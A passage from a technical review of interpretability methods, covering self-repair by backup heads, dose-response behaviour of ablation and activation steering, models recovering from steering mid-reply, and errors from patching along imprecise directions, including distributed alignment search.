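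Ablating a random group may disturb the residual stream by a different amount, so it is an imperfect control. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) uses a stricter control in an image classifier. It shuffles the entries of the change that each ablation makes to the residual stream, then applies the shuffled change at the same place. Ablating all blocks of one type lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of their separate effects, far more than the shuffled changes did. For pairs of neighbouring blocks, however, changes of the same size and relative alignment reproduced most of the excess over the sum of separate effects. An excess for two components may therefore reflect how their disturbances combine, even if neither component backs up the other.

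### The freezing test

A backup's larger contribution might not matter if other components cancelled it. Gong and colleagues tested this by clamping the backups:

1. They ran the intact model and saved the backups' outputs at the last token.
2. They removed the name movers, which lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29.
3. They removed the name movers again, while holding the backups at their saved outputs.

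In step 3, the backups still contributed but could no longer respond to the missing name movers. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so their response had helped preserve the answer. Freezing the eight heads with the highest co-ablation scores lowered the logit difference by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, although the random result varied widely.

Heads other than the known backups also contribute to the repair. GradDrop's top eight heads included none of the known backups, yet freezing those eight caused a loss of 1.36 logits. These losses are not shares of one total, because the unfrozen heads can also respond to the freezing.

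Gong and colleagues also used freezing to test the score on other groups of heads. In 11 of 12 cases, heads with higher scores tended to contribute more to repair, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123. In eight other models, they removed four induction heads and then ten more heads chosen by the score. In every model, this did more damage than removing ten random heads, but in three of them, removing heads chosen by single ablation did even more. The method's strong results on the IOI backups may therefore not carry over to other circuits.

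The freezing test shows that a head's response matters, but not what kind of response it is. If the head normally suppresses "Mary", freezing it keeps the suppression at full strength, and the logit difference falls just as it would if the head were a backup.

### The dose law

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair does not require any component to take over. On their account, the compensating component, which they call a counterweight, already opposes the signal in the intact model. When an ablation removes the signal, the opposition shrinks with it and the output recovers.

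Their main experiments used a true/false task in instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Each model judged pairs of statements that differed in one attribute, such as "The Colosseum is in Rome" and "The Colosseum is in Paris". In each model, the researchers found that swapping the activations of one or two MLP neurons between the two statements cut the logit difference between true and false words by 53% to 57%.

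They then changed the activations by degrees:

new activation = original + k × (partner's activation − original)

The dose k is 0 in the intact model and 1 after a complete swap. At k = ½, the activation is halfway between the two statements and favours neither. The remaining signal is λ = 1 − 2k, which is 1 in the intact model, 0 at the midpoint and −1 after the swap. (Ahmad and colleagues call λ itself the dose.) At each dose, they measured how much a later neuron or direction contributed to the correct answer by giving it the value it would have for the partner statement at the same dose. They found that

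contribution ≈ b + γλ

where b is the contribution at the midpoint and γ is the slope. They define a counterweight as a component with a negative slope, and a relay as one with a positive slope, which passes the signal on.

One neuron in Mistral-7B has b = −0.39 and γ = −0.40. It lowers the logit difference by 0.79 when the signal is intact and by 0.39 when the signal is gone, and has almost no effect when the signal is fully reversed. Removing the signal therefore restores 0.40 logits through this neuron, even though the neuron still opposes the answer. It clearly supports the answer only at doses beyond a complete swap. Other counterweights change sign sooner, such as a neuron in Gemma-2-9B that opposes the correct answer in the intact model but supports it after a complete swap.

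Ordinary ablations also have a dose, but the experimenter does not choose it. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to zero is a dose of 1.5 on the true statement, which reverses the signal and overshoots the partner's value. On the false statement, it is a dose of −0.5, which strengthens the signal. If the neuron's mean activation over the dataset is 2, mean ablation removes the signal exactly for this pair. For a pair with activations of 2.6 and 2.4, the same ablation is a dose of 3 on the first statement and −2 on the second. Studies that use different ablations can therefore measure different points on the same curve.

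### A switch or a line

Deleting a component cannot show how a backup head's contribution changes as the signal weakens, because it gives only two measurements, one with the component present and one with it absent. If the backup acts as a switch, its contribution should stay at its usual level until enough of the signal is gone, then rise quickly. If its response is linear, each equal reduction in the signal should change its contribution by the same amount.

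Gong and colleagues scaled down the name movers' outputs in steps and measured the average damage from also ablating one backup. The damage rose from 0.047 to 0.104 logits, and the increase looks linear, although they describe the backups as dormant. The table shows the measured growth as a percentage of the full increase, next to what a line and a switch with a threshold at 60% would produce.

| Name-mover output removed | Switch | Line | Measured |
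|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 25% | 26% |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 75% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

This rules out one sharp switch shared by all the backups and prompts, but the average could also rise steadily if there were many switches with different thresholds. Plotting each head on each prompt would show whether individual heads switch sharply or respond gradually.

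Ahmad and colleagues found a slope reliably different from zero in 68 of the 81 later directions they tested in the true/false task. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the threshold for reliability. A non-zero average slope does not establish that the relationship is a straight line, because a switch would also produce one.

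Held-out doses give better evidence for the shape. The researchers fitted each line at k = 0, ½ and 1, then predicted the contributions at k = ¼ and ¾. The lines accounted for 65% to 91% of the variance in the held-out measurements, depending on the model. But joining the neighbouring measurements with straight segments reduced the squared error to about a quarter of the line's, and a quadratic curve reduced it to about a sixth. The responses are therefore smooth and nearly straight, with a small but measurable bend.

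The law also often fails beyond a complete swap, where most responses level off and only 10 of the 68 directions stay on their lines. The evidence comes mainly from one task. Ahmad and colleagues selected directions whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for other components.

They also found that the slope tends to be larger when a later direction's input weights align with the output of the neurons that carry the answer, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82. This supports the idea that the connection exists before any ablation, but a switch's connection would also exist beforehand, since ablation does not change the weights. The evidence favouring a gradual response comes from the measurements at intermediate doses.

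A component can respond gradually without ever opposing the answer. If it adds 0.2 logits in the intact model and 0.3 without the signal, its slope is negative, so it counts as a counterweight. But "backup" is a better description, because the component supports the answer throughout. One direction in a Mistral-7B attention head behaves in nearly this way, with b = 0.30 and γ = −0.08.

### Which backup heads respond

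The dispute is partly about heads that both sides measured in the IOI circuit, but they did not use the same ablation:

| Study | Heads changed | Replacement | Effect measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 3 name movers | Average over prompts with three unrelated names | Direct contribution to the logit difference |
| Gong and colleagues | 3 name movers | Zero by default | Change in all logits, and logit difference |
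| Vaidyanathan and colleagues | 3 name movers | Output on one prompt with three unrelated names | Total effect on the logit difference |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Name movers 9.6 and 9.9 | Partial or complete swap with a prompt that exchanges the two names | Contribution at each dose |

These replacements give later heads different inputs. After zero ablation, the name movers write nothing. With unrelated names, they may write "Alice", and after a complete swap they write "John". A later head that suppresses whichever name the name movers write would have nothing to suppress after zero ablation, but after a complete swap it would suppress "John", the wrong answer, and so support "Mary". The same head could therefore appear only to suppress "Mary" less in a study that uses zero ablation, but to actively support "Mary" in one that uses a complete swap.

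Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each backup head's noising effect with the name movers intact and with all three ablated. The table shows the original effect, how much it changed, and the slopes from Ahmad and colleagues.

| Head | Behaviour | Effect with name movers intact | Change when they are ablated | Slope γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Like a name mover | 0.11 | −0.02 | −0.018 |
| 10.1 | Like a name mover | 0.11 | +0.02 | Not reliable |
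| 9.0 | Like a name mover | −0.02 | +0.01 | Not fitted |
| 10.6 | Like a name mover | 0.18 | +0.10 | Not reliable |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" and lowers its score | 0.34 | +0.03 | Not fitted |
| 10.2 | Attends equally to both names | 0.05 | +0.26 | −0.084 |
| 11.9 | Attends equally to both names | 0.05 | +0.07 | −0.018 |
| 11.2 | Attends to the first "John" and raises its score | −0.36 | +0.60 | −0.127 |
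| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.25 | +1.52 | −0.886 |

Three of the four backups that behave like name movers barely change when the name movers are removed, so they are better described as parallel routes that were already contributing. Head 9.0 could not have responded, because it is in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and in an earlier layer than 10.0, so none of their outputs reach it. The same is true of head 9.7. Ablating the name movers can change how later components use these two heads' outputs, but not the outputs themselves.

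This is consistent with the growth that Gong and colleagues found across the whole group. In their experiment, the average effect of ablating one backup rose from 0.05 to 0.10 logits. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' figures, it rose from 0.06 to 0.19. More than half of that rise comes from head 11.2, which lowers the logit difference in the intact model and raises it once the name movers are removed, so the average for the eight backups is a poor guide to a typical one.

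Both sets of measurements rank heads 10.7, 11.2 and 10.2 as the three most responsive in the table, in that order. The change in head 10.7 is larger than the combined change in all eight backups. Heads 10.7 and 11.2 fit the counterweight account well, since both oppose the right answer in the intact model. Head 10.2 does not fit it, because it already helps slightly in the intact model and then helps more.

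Ahmad and colleagues tested ten later heads in the IOI circuit and found that seven followed the dose law, all with negative slopes. They count head 11.6 among the backups. It is one of the two extra heads that Gong and colleagues found from the intact model, not one of the original eight.

The second negative name mover, 11.10, seemed to be an exception to the law. Its contribution fell and then rose as the dose increased, and a line explained only 41% of the variation. Ahmad and colleagues suspected that it was responding to head 10.7 as well as to the name movers. When they included 10.7 in the swap instead of letting it respond, the line explained 97%. A component can therefore have a curved response because another compensating component lies between it and the ablation.

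### How much of the repair is normalisation

Some repair can occur without any component changing its output. Before the model calculates the logits, a normalisation step divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. If an ablation shrinks the stream, this step divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains.

Suppose a head supplies 1 logit out of a total of 3, and removing it reduces the size of the stream by 10%. Normalisation then scales the remaining 2 logits up to 2 / 0.9 = 2.22, which restores 22% of the head's direct effect. Normalisation in earlier layers can also change the inputs to later components.

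Published estimates differ widely, but they measure shares of different quantities:

- Rushing and Nanda found that the final normalisation step could restore up to 30% of an ablated head's direct effect.
- Gong and colleagues held the divisors in every normalisation step at their intact values. The backups kept 81% of the growth in their effects, so rescaling accounted for about 19% of it.
- Ahmad and colleagues calculated that the final step explained at most 4.5% of the change in three selected neurons, one each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

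The figure is low partly because of the intervention used. Ahmad and colleagues replaced an activation with its value on another statement, which does not necessarily shrink the residual stream and at high doses can enlarge it. They warn that their estimate does not apply to deletions. Rescaling also cannot change a contribution's sign, so it cannot explain the neurons whose contribution to the answer changed from negative to positive.

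In Gong and colleagues' experiment, holding the divisors fixed made the backup heads easier to identify, because rescaling had been inflating the effects of heads throughout the model, including many that were not backups. With the divisors fixed, the average growth in the other heads' effects fell from about zero to below zero, and the AUC rose from 0.941 to 0.983.

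## Thresholds, saturation and recovery from steering

The compensating components that Ahmad and colleagues measured respond almost linearly to the dose, but a model's final answer often does not. Doubling the strength of a steering vector can turn a small effect into an almost complete one. A partial effect may therefore mean only that the dose was too low.

### What a single dose cannot tell

Suppose two steering vectors are each meant to change a model's answer from "Paris" to "Rome". This invented table shows the probability of "Rome", counting only the two answers:

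| Dose | Straight response | S-shaped response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 50% |
| 2 | 24% | 88% |
| 3 | 36% | 99.8% |

A researcher who measures only dose 1 gets 12% for both vectors and can't tell a weak vector from one just short of its threshold. The S-shaped response also saturates, rising 76 percentage points from dose 1 to dose 2 but only 12 from dose 2 to dose 3.

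Probability is an S-shaped function of the logit difference, so a response can be S-shaped without a threshold inside the network. The last column comes from a logit difference of 4 × (dose − 1.5), which rises linearly with dose. Plotting the logit difference against the dose shows whether any bend remains.

Comparing two settings at one dose is also unreliable. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) measured full dose-response curves for models in ordinary chat and for the same models working as agents that use tools over several turns. Researchers often summarise the comparison by dividing the effect in agents by the effect in chat. In all five cases Pinto audited, this ratio was above 1 at some doses and below 1 at others.

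Llama-3.1-8B needed more steering as an agent than in chat, reaching half of its maximum effect at dose 5.9 rather than 4.8. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B needed less steering as an agent, and its midpoint fell from 33.0 to 20.6. At doses well above these midpoints, the ratios were almost the same, at 1.00 and 1.04. In all five cases, shifting the curve sideways fitted the data better than changing its height, although the fit was not exact, so the setting mainly changed how much steering the model needed.

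### Words that gain and then lose probability

The measured effect can even shrink as the dose rises. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain why with a simplified model in which each concept is a set of words. Steering with strength α multiplies the probability of each word z by e^(αM(z)), then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1:

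p_α(z) = p(z) e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) e^(αM(z′))

M(z) measures, on a log scale, how much more likely the word is in contexts that express the concept than in the contrasting contexts. The formula implies that

rate of change of log p_α(z) = M(z) − average of M under p_α.

As α grows, probability moves to words with higher M, so the average M rises. A word gains probability until the average exceeds its own M, then loses probability. Only the words with the highest M keep gaining.

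In an invented example, a vector for joy has M = 1 for "happy", M = 2 for "ecstatic" and M = 0 for all other words:

| Strength α | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Both joy words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0.1% | 4% |
| 2 | 23% | 4% | 27% |
| 4 | 36% | 49% | 84% |
| 6 | 9% | 90% | 99% |

A researcher who tracked only "happy" would conclude that steering fails at strength 6, even though the target concept has almost all of the probability at that strength. In the simplified model, the target concept's total probability always rises with steering strength, along an S-shaped curve whose position depends on the prompt.

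Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven language models. To measure how often generated text expressed the concept, they sampled 32 replies to each of 12 prompts at each steering strength and had another model judge each reply. The results mostly followed an S-shaped curve. In some of the exceptions, punctuation became the most likely next token and the text broke down.

### Stable regions in the residual stream

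Some responses are also curved before the conversion to probabilities. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, blended the internal states of two prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in". They replaced the last token's residual stream after the first layer with

A + t(B − A)

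where A and B are the vectors from the two prompts and t runs from 0 to 1. They then measured how far the state after the last layer had moved.

For dissimilar prompts, the final state barely moved at first, then jumped and levelled off. The logit difference followed much the same pattern, so the conversion to probabilities can't explain the jump. Janiak and colleagues infer that the residual stream has stable regions where small changes have little effect on the output. For very similar prompts, such as two sentences that differ only in one word ("mist" or "dust"), the response was nearly linear.

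On 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and sharpened during training, while untrained models gave nearly straight lines. A patch or steering vector that moves the state only halfway could therefore produce almost none of the effect or almost all of it, depending on which side of the jump the state lands on.

### Resistance that depends on direction

Stable regions could be a form of error correction. Researchers commonly assume that language models represent more features than their internal states have dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be at right angles. Each active feature then interferes slightly with others. In theory, a network that computes with such features has to suppress this interference while still responding to the active features.

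Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction by rotating activations:

1. They took the residual stream vector a at an early layer, usually layer 2, for the last token of a short text.
2. They rotated it by an angle θ towards a chosen direction, keeping its length the same: a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · ‖a‖ · u. Here u is the part of the chosen direction at right angles to a, scaled to length 1.
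3. They ran the rest of the model and measured how far the residual stream moved at the second-to-last layer.
4. They repeated this on 30 texts and took the median at each angle.

The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which the response passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, the threshold was half the smaller of their two maximum responses. A small plateau-breaking angle means the model is sensitive to the direction.

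They also rotated towards mixtures of two directions and fitted an exponent p to the angles:

(sin θ cos φ / sin θ₁)^p + (sin θ sin φ / sin θ₂)^p = 1

The pure directions break the plateau at angles θ₁ and θ₂, and φ sets the mixture. If p = 2, a mixture breaks the plateau as easily as the pure directions do, after adjusting for their separate sensitivities. If p is above 2, a mixture needs a larger angle. For an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions, sin θ has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as for either direction alone, which gives the last column of the table.

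| Type of direction | Mean p | 95% interval | Extra push for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive: average difference between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6% |
| Sparse autoencoder: learned by a separate network that breaks activations into many features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4% |
| MELBO: found by searching for large downstream effects | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3% |
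| Average difference between unrelated texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | Under 1% |
| Directions of greatest variation | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | Under 1% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | Under 1% |

The candidate features have a slightly higher p than random directions. The result for contrastive directions held in six models, and p fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated these directions towards random ones. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true features and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. The values in language models may therefore be low because the candidate directions are imperfect.

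Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that the plateaus may reflect a general robustness that models learn, or a tendency to pull unusual states back towards familiar ones, rather than error correction. A high p also isn't enough to identify a feature, because in preliminary searches for directions with high p, they found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

### Why steering fails on some prompts

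A steering strength that works for one prompt may be too low or too high for another. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) steered three small models towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts and sorted the results into too little steering, successful steering and too much steering. The share of successes rose and then fell as the strength increased. The range of strengths that worked varied widely between concepts and somewhat less between prompts.

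Other studies looked for measurements that predict which vectors work. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, each from 250 pairs of activations. One activation in a pair came from an answer that showed the behaviour and the other from an answer that did not. Two properties predicted more reliable steering:

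- Directional agreement: the differences within the pairs point in similar directions. Braun measured this as their average cosine similarity to the steering vector.
- Separability: the two sets of activations overlap little along the steering direction. Braun measured this as the distance between their means divided by their typical spread.

Behaviours with higher directional agreement also had fewer "anti-steerable" prompts, on which the vector pushes the answer opposite to the intended direction. When the differences point in many directions, their average may describe few individual prompts well.

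Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found that separation did not predict success across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B (correlation −0.045). This doesn't necessarily conflict with Braun's result. Bas and Novak measured separation as the size of the difference without dividing by the spread, and they scored written replies, whereas Braun used questions with two possible answers.

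Steering success also depends on the layer. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) applied each model's final output step to its earlier layers and scored each layer by how often the top token was already the right answer. Across 24 pairs of opposing concepts, the best layer's score predicted how well steering worked, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Concepts that scored near zero on both measures account for part of this correlation. Without them, it fell to about 0.5 in two smaller models but stayed above 0.8 in the larger ones.

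In Gemma-2-2B, a vector from "London" to "Paris" changed the continuation of "Big Ben is located in" to "the heart of Paris, France" when applied at layer 22, but did not change it when applied at layer 13, in the middle of the model.

Billa also grouped the prompts on which steering failed to make the target the model's top answer. The group frequencies are ranges across three task families, so they need not sum to 100%.

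| Failure type | Share of failures | What the measurements showed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | 30–90% | The prompt's activation lies on the opposite side of the steering direction |
| Indistinguishable from success | 10–35% | The measurements match those of successful prompts, and the right token ranks 2nd to 5th |
| Chaotic regime | 10–27% | Small random changes have large effects on the output |
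| Low engagement | About 10% | Small random changes have little effect, and the activation lies only slightly along the steering direction |

These groups come from an automatic clustering and separate only moderately well. Billa interprets the "wrong direction" group as prompts for which the model does not encode the concept, but a prompt that starts on the opposite side might just need a larger dose to cross over. The second group includes near misses, which look like complete failures when only top answers are counted.

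### Too little strength or the wrong direction for the prompt

Measuring the same prompt at several doses helps to separate these possibilities. In this invented example, the model prefers the target answer when the logit difference is above 0:

| Dose | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| 1 | −2 | −5.9 | −7 |
| 2 | 2 | −5.8 | −8 |

Steering fails on all three prompts at dose 1. The dose is too low on prompt A, the direction has almost no effect on prompt B, and it moves the output away from the target on prompt C.

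A flat response at low steering strengths is only weak evidence that a direction has no effect, because the model's state may still be inside a region where small changes barely affect the output. The researcher has to keep increasing the strength until the answer changes or the text starts to break down. If the text breaks down first, the direction does not work on that prompt at any usable strength. Random vectors of the same length provide a control, since a large enough push in almost any direction will change the answer.

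### Recovery while the model is writing

Self-repair happens within a single pass through the layers. A model can also recover across tokens during a long reply, because its earlier output becomes part of its input. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.3-70B sometimes interrupts its own off-topic reply and starts again, even though the steering continues.

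In one experiment, researchers gave five models 38 requests for explanations, such as how to calculate a probability, and steered every generated token towards an unrelated topic. The steering directions came from sparse autoencoders, whose learned features are called latents. For each latent, the researchers chose a strength at which the first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 on average. A judge model then looked for explicit restarts, such as "wait, that's not right", and scored each attempt.

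In one example, the vector steered an explanation of probability towards body positions. The model wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly relevant explanation. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75.

When steered, Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of replies, and the new attempt was better in 3.8% of all replies. The four smaller models recovered in fewer than 1% of replies. Without steering, none of 7,892 replies across the models contained a restart. Recovery was most common at intermediate strengths, because weak steering left little to correct and strong steering made the text repetitive.

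To look for a mechanism, McKenzie and colleagues identified 26 latents whose activity differed between replies that matched their prompts and replies paired with the wrong prompts. Setting these latents to zero lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, or from about 185 replies to 137. Several controls suggest that the effect is specific:

- Ablating random latents with similar activity gave a recovery rate of 4.2%, which is not reliably different from 3.8%.
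- The first attempt scored about the same with and without the ablation (27.4 and 26.3), so the ablation did not simply make the steering stronger or weaker.
- On 20 new prompts, the recovery rate was 5.0%, and ablation reduced it by 30% to 45%.

Ablating the latents has only a partial effect, since almost three quarters of the recoveries remain. About half of the latents are more active when the text is off-topic and half when it is on-topic, and ablating either kind reduced recovery by a similar amount. This does not fit the idea that the latents simply detect off-topic text.

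Reading the off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart, so the model doesn't need to detect the steering. When the researchers gave an unsteered model the off-topic start of a reply, it restarted 7.0% to 13.5% of the time and succeeded in about 95% of those cases. Continued steering makes the correction harder. On the same prompts, the steered model restarted only 2% to 3% of the time and succeeded in about half of those cases.

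It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. McKenzie and colleagues compared three kinds of steered text from 447 recoveries. Text with no on-topic beginning scored 8.7, text that continued a clean on-topic passage scored 30.4, and the model's own text after its correction scored 54.5. Recent on-topic words therefore account for about half of the improvement. However, the comparison is biased towards the model's own text, because a reply counts as a recovery only if its later attempt scored higher than its first.

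### Scoring the next token or the whole reply

Recovery can make two measurements of the same intervention differ. In the probability example, a researcher who scored only the first few tokens would record complete success, one who scored the final attempt would record a small effect, and one who scored the whole reply would record something in between.

Such recoveries are too rare to explain a large average shortfall. If each one raised a reply's score from 0 to 75, a rate of 3.8% would raise the average by less than 3 points. The true effect could be larger, since this rate excludes replies that return to the topic without an explicit restart. The rate also depends on the prompt, rising to 14.8% when McKenzie and colleagues told the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic.

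Token probabilities and generated text can give different results even without any recovery. Suppose steering raises a word's probability at some position from 0.001% to 0.1%, a change of 4.6 logits. In a sample of 32 replies, there is still only about a 3% chance that any of them has the word at that position. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that generated text can therefore seem unaffected while the token probabilities are changing.

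Small effects on each token can also add up to a nearly complete effect on the whole reply. If each token has a 1% chance of taking the reply off topic for good, a reply of 300 tokens has a 95% chance of going off topic.

### The limit of raising the dose

If a higher dose produces the predicted answer, the direction may have been right all along. But a high enough dose can also produce the answer by overwhelming everything else in the residual stream. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as α grows, the logits approach

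normalise(v) × (output matrix)

where v is the steering vector. The original state doesn't appear in this expression. Each later layer normalises its input before reading it, so what the layers write stays bounded while αv keeps growing. The final normalisation then shrinks everything except v to almost nothing, and the model gives the same prediction whatever the prompt was.

For a vector that represents joy, the most likely tokens at α = 200 included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". This shows which words the direction promotes, but not whether the model uses the direction when it processes ordinary text.

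The damage begins well before this limit. In the simplified model, the intended shift in the difference between two words' logits grows in proportion to the dose, while the loss on ordinary text rises with the square of the dose when the dose is small. In Bas and Novak's experiments, the target trait peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell throughout.

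Damage can also distort a fitted curve. In one of Pinto's experiments on OLMo-2-7B, the agent's response reached 0.995 at dose 30 but fell to about zero at dose 43, after the text had become incoherent. The fitted curve put the midpoint at 37.1, where the response was falling, which made the agent seem to need 20.4 more units of steering than the chat model. The agent needed 3.6 fewer units than the chat model when the comparison used the dose at which each response first crossed the halfway mark, and Pinto excluded the case.

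Doses above one natural difference, such as concept swaps at double strength, are more likely to create states that the model never produces on its own. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the strength at which the output clearly degenerates, then choosing a lower dose that keeps the loss on ordinary text within a set limit.

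## Directions that miss or overstate a concept

Some partial effects persist at any reasonable dose because the direction only partly matches the concept. Researchers estimate directions from a limited set of prompts, so some error is normal. For instance, the word directions used for the concept swaps in Claude are averages over a thousand prompts and may fit a single prompt only roughly. An error in the direction can weaken an effect or move the output further than the concept itself would.

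### Removing a concept at the wrong angle

Suppose a concept lies along a direction u of length 1, and the residual stream contains an amount c of it. A researcher estimates the direction as d, also of length 1, at an angle θ to u, and subtracts the part of the stream along d. If nothing else in the stream lies along d, that part has length c cos θ, and subtracting it lowers the amount along u by c cos²θ. The amount left along u is

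c − c cos²θ = c sin²θ.

| Angle θ | Cosine similarity | Concept remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.98 | 3% |
| 20° | 0.94 | 12% |
| 30° | 0.87 | 25% |
| 45° | 0.71 | 50% |
| 60° | 0.50 | 75% |

Even when a direction has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the concept's direction u, ablating it leaves a quarter of the concept in place. If later layers respond with a threshold, that quarter may be enough to preserve the answer. The ablation also moves the state at right angles to u by c sin θ cos θ, which is 0.43c at 30°, and later layers may react to that movement too.

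### Patching at the wrong angle

The sideways movement matters more in patching, where it can add to the effect or subtract from it. Let Δ be the source run's state minus the base run's state at one site, and let w be the gradient of the output measure, which gives the change in the output per unit step in each direction. Patching along d copies only the part of Δ that lies along d, so it moves the state by (d·Δ)d. If w stays roughly constant over that step, the effect is

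e(d) = (d·w)(d·Δ).

The first factor is how strongly the output responds to d, and the second is how much the two runs differ along d. Patching the whole state changes the output by w·Δ.

Tanyel and Ayvaz illustrate the rule in two dimensions. The two runs differ only along the first coordinate, so Δ = (1, 0), but the output responds equally to both coordinates, so w = (1, 1). Patching the whole state has an effect of 1. The table gives the effect of patching a single direction d. Positive angles turn from Δ towards w, and "the rest" is the direction at right angles to d.

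| Angle of d from Δ | Effect of d | Effect of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| −45° | 0 | 1 |
| −30° | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 0° | 1 | 0 |
| 22.5° | 1.21 | −0.21 |
| 30° | 1.18 | −0.18 |
| 45° | 1 | 0 |

A 30° error in the direction can lose two thirds of the effect or overstate it by 18%, depending on which side the error is on. In both cases the patch moves the first coordinate by 0.75 instead of 1. It also moves the second coordinate, where the two runs do not differ, down by 0.43 in the first case and up by 0.43 in the second. The effects are therefore 0.75 − 0.43 = 0.32 and 0.75 + 0.43 = 1.18.

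Each row sums to 1, and the same holds in any number of dimensions. If d₁, d₂ and so on are directions of length 1 at right angles to one another that together span the space, then Δ is the sum of its parts (dᵢ·Δ)dᵢ. Multiplying by w gives

w·Δ = e(d₁) + e(d₂) + …

One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the other directions have a negative combined effect. A larger effect does not mean that the direction isolates the concept better. In the table, the direction along which the two runs differ has an effect of 1, and the direction with the largest effect is 22.5° away from it.

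The rule is first order, so it ignores the curvature behind interactions and thresholds. It works well at the last position after the last layer, where patching the whole state must produce the total effect. Across thirteen models, the median difference between the rule's value for the whole state and the measured total effect ranged from 0.05% to 3.8%.

### Distributed alignment search

Researchers can also train a direction until patching along it gives the answers that the hypothesis predicts. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced this method as distributed alignment search (DAS). They motivate it with a tiny network that computes "p and q". Its first layer rotates the two inputs by 20°, so each hidden unit mixes them:

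H₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

H₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

output = H₁ + H₂ − 1.8

True is 1, false is 0, and a positive output means "true". On the input (false, true), the output is −1.20. If H₁ stores p, copying H₁ from the input (true, true) should change the answer to "true", but the output rises only to −0.26, which is 73% of the way to the source run's 0.08. Rotating the hidden state back by 20° makes the new coordinates exactly p and q, and copying the first of them gives the full 0.08.

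In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so DAS searches for it:

1. Choose a variable in the causal model, a site in the network and the number of dimensions, k, that the variable may occupy.
2. Rotate the base state and the source state at that site with the same matrix.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base state with those of the source state, then rotate back.
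4. Run the rest of the network and compare its output with the causal model's prediction.
5. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to make the predicted output more likely, keeping the network's own weights fixed, and repeat.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that takes two pairs of items and decides whether the items match in both pairs or in neither. DAS found a subspace for the comparison within each pair, with an IIA of 100%.

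Choosing k too small can also cause partial effects. A single direction holds only one number, which can be enough for a variable with two values. But when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS on an IOI task with twenty possible names, even the best single direction fell short of the total effect in every model. Subspaces of 16 or more dimensions exceeded the total effect. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes Boundless DAS, which learns the size of the subspace along with the rotation, so the researcher does not have to search for the size by hand.

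### Why learned directions overshoot

DAS usually minimizes cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the patched model gives to the predicted answer. This loss keeps falling as the probability approaches 1, so a direction that gives the answer a probability of 90% has a lower loss than one that gives 70%, even if the source run itself gives 70%. Tanyel and Ayvaz call such objectives "effect-seeking" and prove that, to first order, an objective that rewards only a larger average effect selects the direction with the largest effect available at the site.

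For a single pair of prompts, that direction lies halfway between Δ and w. If the angle between Δ and w is θ, its effect relative to whole-state patching is

½ (1 + 1 / cos θ).

This gives 1.21 at 45°, as in the table, and 1.5 at 60°. On tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° at the last position after the last layer, for which the formula gives 3.3. Most of the difference between the two runs' final states is irrelevant to the choice between the answers, so a learned direction can overshoot by a lot.

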